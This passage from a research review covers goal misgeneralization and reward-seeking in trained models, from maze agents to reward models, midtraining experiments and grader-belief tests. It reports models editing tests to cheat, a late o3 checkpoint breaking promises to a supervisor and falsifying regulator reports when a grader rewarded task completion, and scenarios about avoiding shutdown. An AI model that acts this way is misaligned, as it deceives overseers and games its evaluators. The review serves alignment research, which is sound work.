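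One of their agents had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which was an ordinary failure. When they instead replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it around an obstacle course, losing points all the way, even though it could see the losses. Because it could still navigate and follow competently, it did far worse than an agent moving at random.

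The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions with two unknowns, such as "j + o − 6", by first asking the user for their values. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given "6 + 2", which has none, it asked "What's 6?" Every example was consistent with both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question".

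An agent can also learn a goal that is partly right. In a grid game, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained it on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, the monsters were often all gone eventually, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour fell between "shields always" and "shields when there are monsters". Training on 100-step games fixed the problem.

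Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of these examples to show the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

### What an agent sees as yellow

In another maze, Langosco's team trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it preferred colour over shape.

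Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw, and most of 100 agents still chose the gem over a red line. When they used a green line instead, many agents chose the line, while others trained identically except for the random seed still chose the gem.

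The explanation seems to be how computers store colour. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is red plus green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one, and nothing in training favours either. An agent that relies on the green grid can hardly see a red line, so it goes to the gem, whatever the shapes are. On a black background, agents divided about evenly between red and green lines. That choice accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to the red line, leaving 44% unexplained.

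"Prefers colour to shape" accurately described the results of the first test but predicted the results of the next one poorly. The agent may have learned a goal that is not among the candidates people wrote down in advance. Rare outcomes are also easy to miss. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating competently. Someone who retrained the agent ten times would probably never have seen that behaviour.

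### One goal after another

Assistants go through several stages of training, each with its own objective. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how a sequence of stages affects an agent's goals. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object and others on two in sequence, for 3 million steps per object. In some cases the maze also held another object that earned no reward. This gave 298 agents with different training histories.

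Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first. During training, the agents had never had to choose between two rewarded objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young used three quarters of each agent's pairs to give every object a score, like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Choices this consistent make it reasonable to say that an agent has preferences.

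Shape usually had more influence than colour, although the yellow gem had first suggested the opposite. The cross shape had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. A feature's influence seems to depend on how the designers drew the maze as well as on the kind of network.

Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still favoured blue things and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew in the second stage, and it learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. This resembles gradient starvation in classifiers.

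Brown and Young account for all of this with a small model. Each feature has a value, and the agent is more likely to go to an object whose features have a high total value. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level T:

new w = w + [(T − φ·Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

Here φ marks which features the object has, w holds the quantities that training changes, and S sets how readily the agent learns each feature. The bracket measures how far the object's value still is from T. If all features are equally easy to learn, w is just the list of feature values, and training splits the shortfall equally between the object's features. With T = 4 and all values starting at zero, the results are:

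| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the red cross already has a value of 2 when training on it begins, because it is red. Only 2 points remain to be split between its color and shape, so crosses end up with a value of 1 instead of 2, while the value of diamonds doesn't change. Reversing the training order produces a different agent. If the two goals had nothing in common, each would get its full 4 points and the order wouldn't matter, which is roughly what the experiments found. In the version fitted to real agents, some features are easier to learn than others, and training on a red cross raises the value of crosses about twice as much as the value of red.

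Given only an agent's training history, the fitted model correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. The figure falls to 79.0% when the comparison ignores trials in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model, but its error was hardly greater on agents left out of the fitting. A version given only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7%. A version given both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model, at 87.1% and 78.6%, so order mattered little overall, though it had real effects in particular cases.

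The model also made useful predictions about two-stage agents, although Brown and Young had fitted it only to one-stage agents. This is encouraging for forecasting what a training process will produce. But they ran each training history with only one random seed, and the yellow-line experiments show how much the seed can change the result. They argue that having many similar histories partly makes up for this. They also used only one type of network and one training method, and their goals divided neatly into colour and shape, whereas honesty and helpfulness may be harder to separate.

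### Reward models that agree until someone uses them

A reward model can itself be underspecified. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Developers fit it to human comparisons by assuming that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Only the difference between two scores matters here. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt wouldn't change any prediction, so the comparisons can't determine the overall level of the scores. This ambiguity is harmless when a developer uses one reward model to rank responses to one prompt. Ambiguity about which qualities of a response raise its score is more serious.

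Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested reward models for underspecification by varying the random seed, as their co-author D'Amour had done with classifiers. They pretrained a language model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out comparisons of assistant replies, the largest models agreed with the human choice 69.2% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points.

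They then used the reward models to choose the best of several replies from a language model. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models chose the same reply.

| Number of replies | Different pretraining seeds | Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seeds | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.2% | 86.0% | 50% |
| 8 | 53.6% | 63.5% | 12.5% |
| 32 | 34.5% | 46.6% | 3.1% |

Some of this disagreement may be trivial, since several of the 32 replies might be about equally good, but the scores suggest that not all of it is. In Reddit summarization, the summary that a reward model scored highest out of 64 received an average of 2.88 from that model, 2.63 from reward models with the same pretraining run, and 2.35 from reward models with other pretraining runs. The response that a reward model scores highest tends to be one it overrates, and models that share its pretraining tend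 to overrate the same response. The later behaviour of Yang and Park's small models with internal maps also depended heavily on the pretraining seed.

As reinforcement learning trained a summarization model to score higher on one reward model, the reward models' rankings of its summaries agreed less and less. The model was moving towards the kinds of text that the reward models ranked differently.

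### Why averaging helps only sometimes

One obvious remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. Suppose each model's error has variance s², and any two models' errors have correlation ρ. The error in the average of k models then has variance

s² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Averaging five models whose errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) cuts the variance to a fifth of a single model's. If ρ = 0.8, the variance falls only to 84%, and even an unlimited number of models couldn't bring it below 80%, because averaging doesn't remove errors that the models share.

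The experiments follow this pattern. Each method selected the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared that summary with one from the original language model. The summary selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. An average of five reward models that shared their pretraining won 87.3%, and an average of five with separate pretraining won 90.0%. The larger model was trained on the same human comparisons as the models it evaluated, so it could make the same mistakes. A second evaluation model, which wasn't trained on those comparisons, also favoured the averages, but it found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made responses worse.

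Even separately pretrained reward models shared some errors, which policies learned to exploit during reinforcement learning. About 8% of the assistant replies in the training comparisons contained lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly half with three of the five reward models, and also with the average of all five. Reddit summaries doubled in length, while summaries trained to be factually accurate became short and left out numbers.

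A more cautious rule, such as lowering the score when the reward models disagree, doesn't prevent this, because the models agree on these responses. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that differences between models' scores can signal uncertainty about borderline cases like those in the training data, but reinforcement learning moves the assistant far from such cases, to responses where all the models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Averaging reduces scatter but doesn't correct mistakes the models share.

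### Scoring a familiar character

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) suggest one possible source of shared mistakes. They fine-tuned reward models to tell which of two responses better follows an instruction, then tested them on different material, using 69 pairs of training and test data in all. Their largest model was LLaMA-30B, an early open language model from Meta.

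A reward model trained only on Python programming chose the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. This initial result seemed to show that the model had learned what following an instruction means.

The researchers then built tests in which following the instruction conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. Some prompts asked for a simple answer in a certain form and mentioned that anyone who broke the rule would receive $100. Reward models often preferred the response that broke it. Other prompts asked for a wrong answer. The reward model trained on programming chose correctly in 42% of these cases. The same language model could reach 95% after training on such examples, so it had the ability, but ordinary fine-tuning hadn't brought it out.

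Clymer and colleagues conclude that the reward models favoured personas that resemble internet text. In ordinary writing, people who hear about $100 tend to want it, and people who answer questions try to get them right. The researchers base this conclusion on how often the reward models agreed with a much cruder method, which picks whichever response the language model gave a higher probability before fine-tuning. The two agreed on 70% of the test examples, while the reward models were right on only 66%. Lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning picks up features more easily when they are common in the pretraining text, but they call their evidence for this weak.

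Whether a reward model learned to score a character depended on its training data. One trained on visual puzzles got 94% on one test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user regardless of the facts. Larger models were better at carrying a skill from one subject to another, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose misunderstandings.

Here too, for most of the pairs they checked, replacing just 6 of the 650 training examples with ones from the test data completely changed how the model generalized. Length was the exception. When the preferred response in training was always the shorter one, the model kept favouring short responses even after 10% of the examples contradicted this. Its training error fell almost to zero, so it may have memorized those examples, as the bird classifiers did.

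Methods that searched for a suitable direction in the model's internal activity did better overall than ordinary fine-tuning, but even the best of them scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 hardest pairs.

### A tie or a rewarded mistake

In CoinRun, running to the end and going for the coin earned the same reward during training, and the designers could fix this by adding a few levels where the two earned different rewards. If the raters who train a reward model actually prefer the unintended feature, more data from the same raters will only teach the model to favor it more strongly. The two problems need different remedies, and with reward models it can be hard to tell which one a developer has.

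A preference that the training data rewarded can look the same in the finished model as one the data neither rewarded nor penalized, so a first step is to look at the comparisons themselves. In the comparisons of assistant replies, lists were about as common among rejected responses as among preferred ones. Judging by this simple count, raters hadn't rewarded lists, and the reward models acquired the preference some other way. In the comparisons of Reddit summaries, preferred responses were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more from the original post. The raters had therefore slightly rewarded both features, or something that went with them, and reinforcement learning turned a slight preference into summaries twice as long.

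Counting alone can mislead, because a longer answer may also be more complete. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in preference models, instead changes one feature at a time. In its test for vagueness, a language model rewrites an answer to touch on many points without explaining any, then rewrites that version to be concrete at roughly the same length. A reward model that favours the vague version can't be responding just to length. If people shown the same pair choose the concrete version, human preference doesn't explain the reward model's choice either. If they also choose the vague one, the developer needs better raters or better instructions for them, and retraining with new seeds won't help.

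Sometimes the records don't show whether training failed to distinguish between two goals or rewarded the wrong one. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful requests. On harmless ones, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same reply, so training would not have favored either goal. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, and they might have preferred the advice on stealing. One of the model's developers guessed that raters were divided on such requests, some preferring the harmful answer and others marking it down.

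## Language models trained on examples that two motives explain

InstructGPT's advice on stealing is hard to interpret because outsiders can't see how often helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in its training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing training examples in which two motives would always lead to the same answer, then testing the model on cases where they would lead to different answers. Several groups ran experiments of this kind, or close to it, in 2026. None of these experiments distinguishes all three candidate targets (goodness, rater approval and the assistant persona) from one another.

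### Ships, crews and a charter

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow either of two rules. The Coin rule picks the crew with the lowest total price. The Charter ignores price. It excludes crews that lack the skill or specialty for the voyage or have already made three voyages that week, then picks the remaining crew with the fewest voyages that year. Further rules break ties.

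In one training example, a voyage needs three sailors for five days and has a difficulty of 4. Only one of the five crews, Kest, has enough skill. Kest charges a fee of 40 coins, 20 coins per sailor per day, and 65 coins for its specialty, for a total of 405 (40 + 20 × 3 × 5 + 65). The next cheapest crew, Uvara, costs 510. The Charter and Coin rules both pick Kest, so the example can't be used to tell which rule the clerk is using. If Kest's fee were 400 coins, its total would be 765, and the Charter would still pick Kest but Coin would pick Uvara. Kest would then cost one and a half times as much as Uvara, which is about the average ratio between the Charter's choice and the cheapest crew in the test cases.

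The models went through three stages of training. The first was midtraining, which is further training on ordinary documents between pretraining and post-training. Developers use it to shape how later training generalizes. One copy of each model trained on invented memos, audits and blog posts about clerks who follow the Charter exactly. Another trained on similar documents about clerks who maximize profit, and a control copy trained on unrelated text. All the copies then received the same general training in following instructions. Finally, they trained on 8,192 voyage assignments, which mostly gave the clerk's choice without a reason.

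The table shows results for GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, after midtraining on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Each cell gives the percentage of Charter choices, then the percentage of Coin choices, on voyages where the rules disagree.

| Midtraining documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 examples favour Coin | 164 examples favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
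| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Unrelated text | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Coin | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

The other answers named a different crew or were unreadable. Unreadable answers made up 38% of the total for the Coin model whose contrary examples also favoured Coin.

When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents determined which rule the model followed. The voyage assignments were identical for all three copies, so they can't explain the difference between 90% and 5%. This is good evidence that when two motives score equally well in training, another factor can determine which one a language model acquires, and that developers can influence that factor. The effect was smaller in smaller models. After Charter midtraining, a model with 27 billion weights made the Charter choice 75% of the time and one with 12 billion made it 65% of the time, while the midtraining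 made no difference to one with 4 billion.

Without a deliberate push, the smallest control copies chose Coin about 80% of the time. Adding up a price may be easier to learn than applying a ranked list of conditions, or pretraining may have made profit a familiar motive. Four controls with 27 billion weights differed only in how much unrelated text they had trained on, yet their share of Charter choices ranged from 26% to 43%. Baines and colleagues trained most versions just once, so a difference of ten percentage points between two models may mean little.

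### A few contrary examples

Replacing 2% of the ambiguous examples (164 of 8,192) with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut the Charter model's Charter choices from 90% to 13% and the Coin model's Coin choices from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal in both directions, but the Coin model still chose Coin slightly more often than the Charter.

The paper's counts for the contrary examples range from 45,000 to 180,000 tokens, all tiny next to 190 million. Increasing the Charter midtraining to a billion tokens barely helped, and the model still chose the Charter only 17% of the time after the contrary examples.

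This result is less strange than the token counts make it seem, because the 164 examples favouring Coin mean the training data are no longer ambiguous. Coin explains all of the data and the Charter explains only 98%, so a model that keeps to the Charter makes mistakes in training that it could avoid by switching to Coin. A similar share of counterexamples had a strong effect in CoinRun. Midtraining seems to have mattered here mainly when both motives explained the data equally well, so it lost most of its influence once Coin explained them better.

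It is harder to explain another version of the experiment this way, in which 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the Charter and 10% favoured Coin. Each rule explained 90% of the examples, so neither had an advantage, yet most of the effect of midtraining still disappeared. This mixture may be closer to real post-training, where different raters reward different things.

After purely ambiguous training, the Charter model chose the Charter's crew at about the same rate however much that crew cost. After training with the Coin examples, it chose that crew less often as the price difference grew. Its choices then resembled a trade-off between the Charter and cost rather than a simple switch from one rule to the other.

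### What the models wrote about the Charter

Baines and colleagues also questioned the two Charter models, one trained only on ambiguous examples and the other with 2% Coin examples. They quizzed both on the Charter's rules and asked how they would pick a crew. They then asked about situations outside the invented world, such as whether to order from the supplier that a fairness policy favours or from a cheaper one.

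The two models answered almost identically. Both showed knowledge of the Charter and mostly endorsed following rules over making a profit, but one followed the Charter in 90% of conflicts and the other in 13%. A developer relying on such questions would have had no reason to prefer either model. This is a practical reason to identify a model's target by what it does when the aims conflict, since its stated motives may stay the same when its choices change.

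### Rules that the examples never used

A model that has learned to follow the Charter should apply all of it, including rules that never mattered in its training examples. Baines and colleagues tested this with two of the seven rules for choosing a crew, the weekly limit on voyages and a tie-breaker based on how often a crew had deferred a voyage. Both rules appeared in the midtraining documents, but none of the voyage assignments in the final stage depended on them. All the examples in this experiment favoured the Charter over Coin, so they were not ambiguous.

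GLM-4.5-Air almost always made the Charter's choice on conflicts decided by the other five rules, with or without Charter midtraining. On conflicts decided by the two omitted rules, midtraining raised the share of these choices from 19% to 53%. In the model with 27 billion weights, the share rose only from 26% to 37%. The midtraining documents therefore helped the models extend the Charter to new cases, but not reliably.

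Part of that help came from worked cases. About half the midtraining documents showed a clerk applying the rules to particular crews, and the rest only described the practice and its purpose. Replacing the worked cases for the omitted rules with more description reduced the benefit in both models. In a separate test on the model with 12 billion weights, the researchers removed the worked cases for every rule and returned to ambiguous fine-tuning. The model then chose the Charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% with the worked cases and 22% with no Charter documents. Developers hope that explaining a principle will cover situations they can't demonstrate, but explanation alone had a fairly weak effect in this test.

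Fine-tuning could even undo some of what midtraining had taught. In another experiment, the models trained on documents about "Python 4", an invented programming language with rules such as ending every line with two semicolons. GLM-4.5-Air was then fine-tuned on 1,024 examples, most of them Python 4 programs, that used four of the rules but not four others. Its use of the first four rose from 76% to 91% on questions designed to call for them, while its use of the other four fell from 75% to 50%.

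### Reinforcement learning on the same voyages

In all these voyage experiments, the model learned by copying the right answers (supervised fine-tuning). Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on ambiguous voyages, using a different model with 26 billion weights. They report that Charter midtraining had an effect of 34% after supervised fine-tuning but only 8% after reinforcement learning, although their full results imply about 20 points for the first figure. The models trained by reinforcement learning came to prefer Coin with or without Charter midtraining.

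The reward can't have caused that preference directly, because both rules earned the same reward on every training voyage. The preference may have come from the model already choosing Coin a little more often than the Charter before the final stage. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever the model does when it succeeds, so the more common way of reaching the right answer is reinforced more often.

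The researchers also tested a version that wrote out its reasoning first. Midtraining had a moderate effect, which reinforcement learning reduced slightly. The model sometimes quoted phrases from the Charter in its reasoning and then picked the cheaper crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always generalize this poorly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. But they rewarded the good behaviour itself, so they didn't test what a model learns when two motives explain its training examples equally well.

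The voyage experiments distinguish between two versions of the assistant persona, a clerk who follows rules and one who seeks profit. They don't distinguish the persona from goodness, because neither rule is clearly the right one to follow. They also don't distinguish it from seeking rater approval, because no rater preferred a worse answer.

### Cream cheese and two reasons for liking it

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gave earlier support to the idea of settling ambiguous training with documents. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave. In one experiment, midtraining documents linked a liking for cream cheese to either a concern for affordability or pro-American values. The model then trained on examples that favoured cream cheese, a preference that either value could explain. Li and colleagues found that the documents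 could shape which broader value the model took from these examples.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models and looked for a more specific effect. Documents that mention America favourably might make a model more pro-American even if it never sees the cheese examples. To show that midtraining changes what the model learns from the examples, the examples must have a larger effect after midtraining than without it. If T measures the value in question, the test is whether this quantity is positive:

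[T(documents and examples) − T(documents only)] − [T(examples only) − T(neither)]

Testing two values in six models gave twelve comparisons. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were too close to zero to tell whether there was an effect. Models also weren't consistent across the two values. The one with the largest effect for affordability, 0.20, had almost none for America.

Li and colleagues' method looked better on a test of whether AI agents take harmful actions. Baines and colleagues checked the models that Li's team had released. One of them, based on Qwen2.5-32B, initially had a misalignment score of 0.67, which fell to 0.48 after fine-tuning on good examples and to 0.03 when midtraining preceded the fine-tuning. The benefit was much smaller for Qwen3-32B, whose score was 0.14 without midtraining and 0.11 with it.

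Midtraining also gave some protection against contrary examples here. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples opposed the spec, the Qwen2.5 model scored 0.31 with midtraining and 0.65 without it. At 20%, even the midtrained model scored 0.67. The near-total loss of the Charter motive after 164 examples therefore doesn't happen in every setting, and how long a midtrained motive lasts probably depends on the model and the task.

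The cheese experiment, like the voyages, distinguishes between two personas with different values. The test of harmful actions doesn't distinguish between any of the three targets, because a model could avoid harm whether it aimed at goodness, approval, or acting like the assistant in the spec.

### Stories about AI in the training data

Documents could also influence an assistant by describing how AI systems usually behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text. For some models, they added invented documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved well or badly when the stakes were high. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios and asked which of two options they would choose as an AI assistant. One option was always misaligned but offered an advantage,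 such as avoiding shutdown.

A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered this to 9%, and adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. Removing most discussion of AI from the web text lowered it only to 31%. Many of the added documents described situations like those in the questions, which could explain the result. But on another set of questions without matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AI still reduced misaligned choices from 40% to 6%, while those about badly behaved AI made no difference.

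The benefit lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that models imitate whatever AI behaviour they have seen described.

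A larger experiment in March 2026 gave less encouraging results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes midtraining a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on some of the same documents. One copy trained on good examples, one on bad examples and one on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning for reasoning, but no safety training.

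On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the copy with good examples and the copy with bad examples scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy with neither. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy with bad examples did better than the one with good examples. On agentic tasks, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have helped by making alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

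OpenAI's experiment differed from the earlier one in model size, when the documents were introduced, and the kind of post-training, so it can't show which difference weakened the effect. It does suggest that answers to multiple-choice questions about an AI assistant poorly predict what the assistant will do in a realistic task. Both studies compare a well-behaved assistant persona with a badly behaved one, but they can't separate the persona from goodness because the well-behaved characters in the documents do what is right.

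### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Distinguishing a model that seeks rater approval from one that does what users want requires a different kind of test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by changing what a model had learned about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training.

They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which is earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could fake a passing test but doesn't, because it reasons that a grader would probably notice the fake. That model is seeking reward even though it behaves as intended.

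The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize such a prompt as a test and act accordingly. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks while users prefer single ones, and in another set these preferences are reversed. The documents describe the preferences but never show an AI system acting on them, so the model can't just copy the behaviour.

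Each set of documents produces a separate copy of the model. If R is the share of programs that use double quotation marks, the measure is:

gap = R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − R(grader prefers single, users prefer double)

If the first copy used double quotation marks in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would favour the users. The conflict between grader and users is essential. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models sometimes inferred that everyone else shared it. (For most results the researchers compare log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), because a percentage that is already near 0 or 100 has little room to move.)

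They checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each version had been trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The original model had leaned that way too, so the training may not have overcome its earlier preference.

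### Later checkpoints and broken promises

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or copies saved at different points in training, from a reinforcement learning run that trained the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, using three choices of coding style to set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law against one another in pairs.

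Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of users, leadership and EU law. The gaps among those three changed much less, but they should have grown too if the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

Quotation marks have no moral importance, so the researchers also tested a choice between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but later needed that tool to complete its work. For one copy of each checkpoint, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. For the other copy, the documents swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

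| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If keeping the promise is the right thing to do, a model that aimed to be good would keep it in both columns. A model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership would break it more often in the right-hand column. The late checkpoint did neither, and its behaviour best fits the aim of winning raters' approval. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same widening gap between the early and late checkpoints.

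The promise test therefore distinguishes rater approval from goodness, at least in this one situation. It doesn't distinguish goodness from the assistant persona, because an honest assistant character would also keep its promise. The coding-style tests distinguish rater approval only from following the wishes of users or developers, since neither style of quotation mark is better.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On one of the coding-style choices, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models had apparently learned something broader than those methods.

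In CoinRun, designers could correct the agent by adding levels with the coin in a different place. Højmark and colleagues point out that this remedy may not work against reward-seeking. Developers could add examples in which pleasing the grader used to lead to bad answers, and correct the grader so that it rewards good ones. But a model that aims at approval can give the good answers and earn full reward. It has learned more about the grader, but it may still aim at approval.

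### How far the o3 result extends

All the evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run, which did not include the safety training that OpenAI's released models go through. Most of the tests were short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. On the early checkpoint, for example, training on either set of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because honesty comes up so often in both sets.

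In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The later checkpoint did not show the increase seen in o3. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result is hard to interpret because it might reflect the documents and not the model. They had needed many attempts to write documents that worked. Still, the Olmo result is a good reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. The amount and variety of the training might matter.

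### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Some researchers have borrowed mathematics from evolutionary biology to work out which traits spread during reinforcement learning. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the Price equation, which relates a change in a trait's frequency to how the trait goes together with success. In a simple form, suppose a training step multiplies the probability of each response by a factor w. The average of w is 1, because the probabilities must still add up to one. Let z be 1 for responses that have the trait and 0 for the others. The trait's frequency is then E[z] before the step and E[wz] after it, so the change is:

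E[wz] − E[z] = Cov(w, z)

If 20% of a model's responses include reasoning about the grader, and a training step makes those responses 10% more likely on average, their share rises to 22%. This can happen even if the reasoning doesn't help earn reward, as long as it tends to occur alongside something that does, such as checking the work. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking, and their estimates closely matched the changes they measured in language models. On ambiguous data, two motives lead to equally good answers, so neither has a direct advantage, but one could still spread if it tends to occur with other traits that earn reward.

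Such equations can make useful forecasts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes predictions based on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much reward it brings. After fitting one constant on a single run, the developers predicted the gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. They predicted rewards, though, and motives are much harder to measure.

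*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a related framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test arguments about those pressures.

*Physics of RL*, a post that uses a toy model, predicts that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because following the grader's preferences can work in many environments.

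A simplified example shows why training in a variety of environments could matter. Suppose developers train a model on 100,000 practice attempts, and it reasons about the grader in one attempt in 1,000. Each environment also has its own trick, which works only there and occurs in one attempt in 100. If all the attempts take place in one environment, the trick occurs 1,000 times and the reasoning 100 times, so training strengthens the trick more. If the developers spread the attempts evenly over 100 environments, each trick occurs only 10 times. The reasoning still occurs 100 times in total, and each success can strengthen it in every environment. With ten environments, each trick would occur as often as the reasoning. If the reasoning were ten times rarer, that would take 100 environments.

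The toy model in *Physics of RL* has a similar trade-off. In the model, reward-seeking that is very rare at first can still become dominant if the training is varied enough. A toy model can't show how common reward-seeking is in a real assistant before training, or how well it carries over from one environment to another. The o3 experiment doesn't test the prediction either, because it followed one run without changing how varied the training was.

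The prediction would complicate the usual advice about shortcuts, which is to train on more varied data. Variety makes it harder for a model to rely on a trick that works in only one place, such as running to the right. Seeking the grader's approval works across many environments, but so does doing what the user actually wants, so variety gives both an advantage over narrow tricks. It favours seeking approval over doing what the user wants only if reasoning about the grader is more common to begin with, or if graders often reward answers that aren't good.

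## Evidence that behaviour outside training follows regular patterns

Researchers can often predict what a model will do outside its training distribution from what they measure inside it. Test scores can predict scores on new data very closely, and a bad habit that a language model learns in one subject can spread to others by a predictable amount. These regularities are the best evidence against concluding from the earlier experiments that a trained model might do anything once the data change, though most of them don't help predict which of two equally rewarded motives a model will learn.

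### Accuracy on the line

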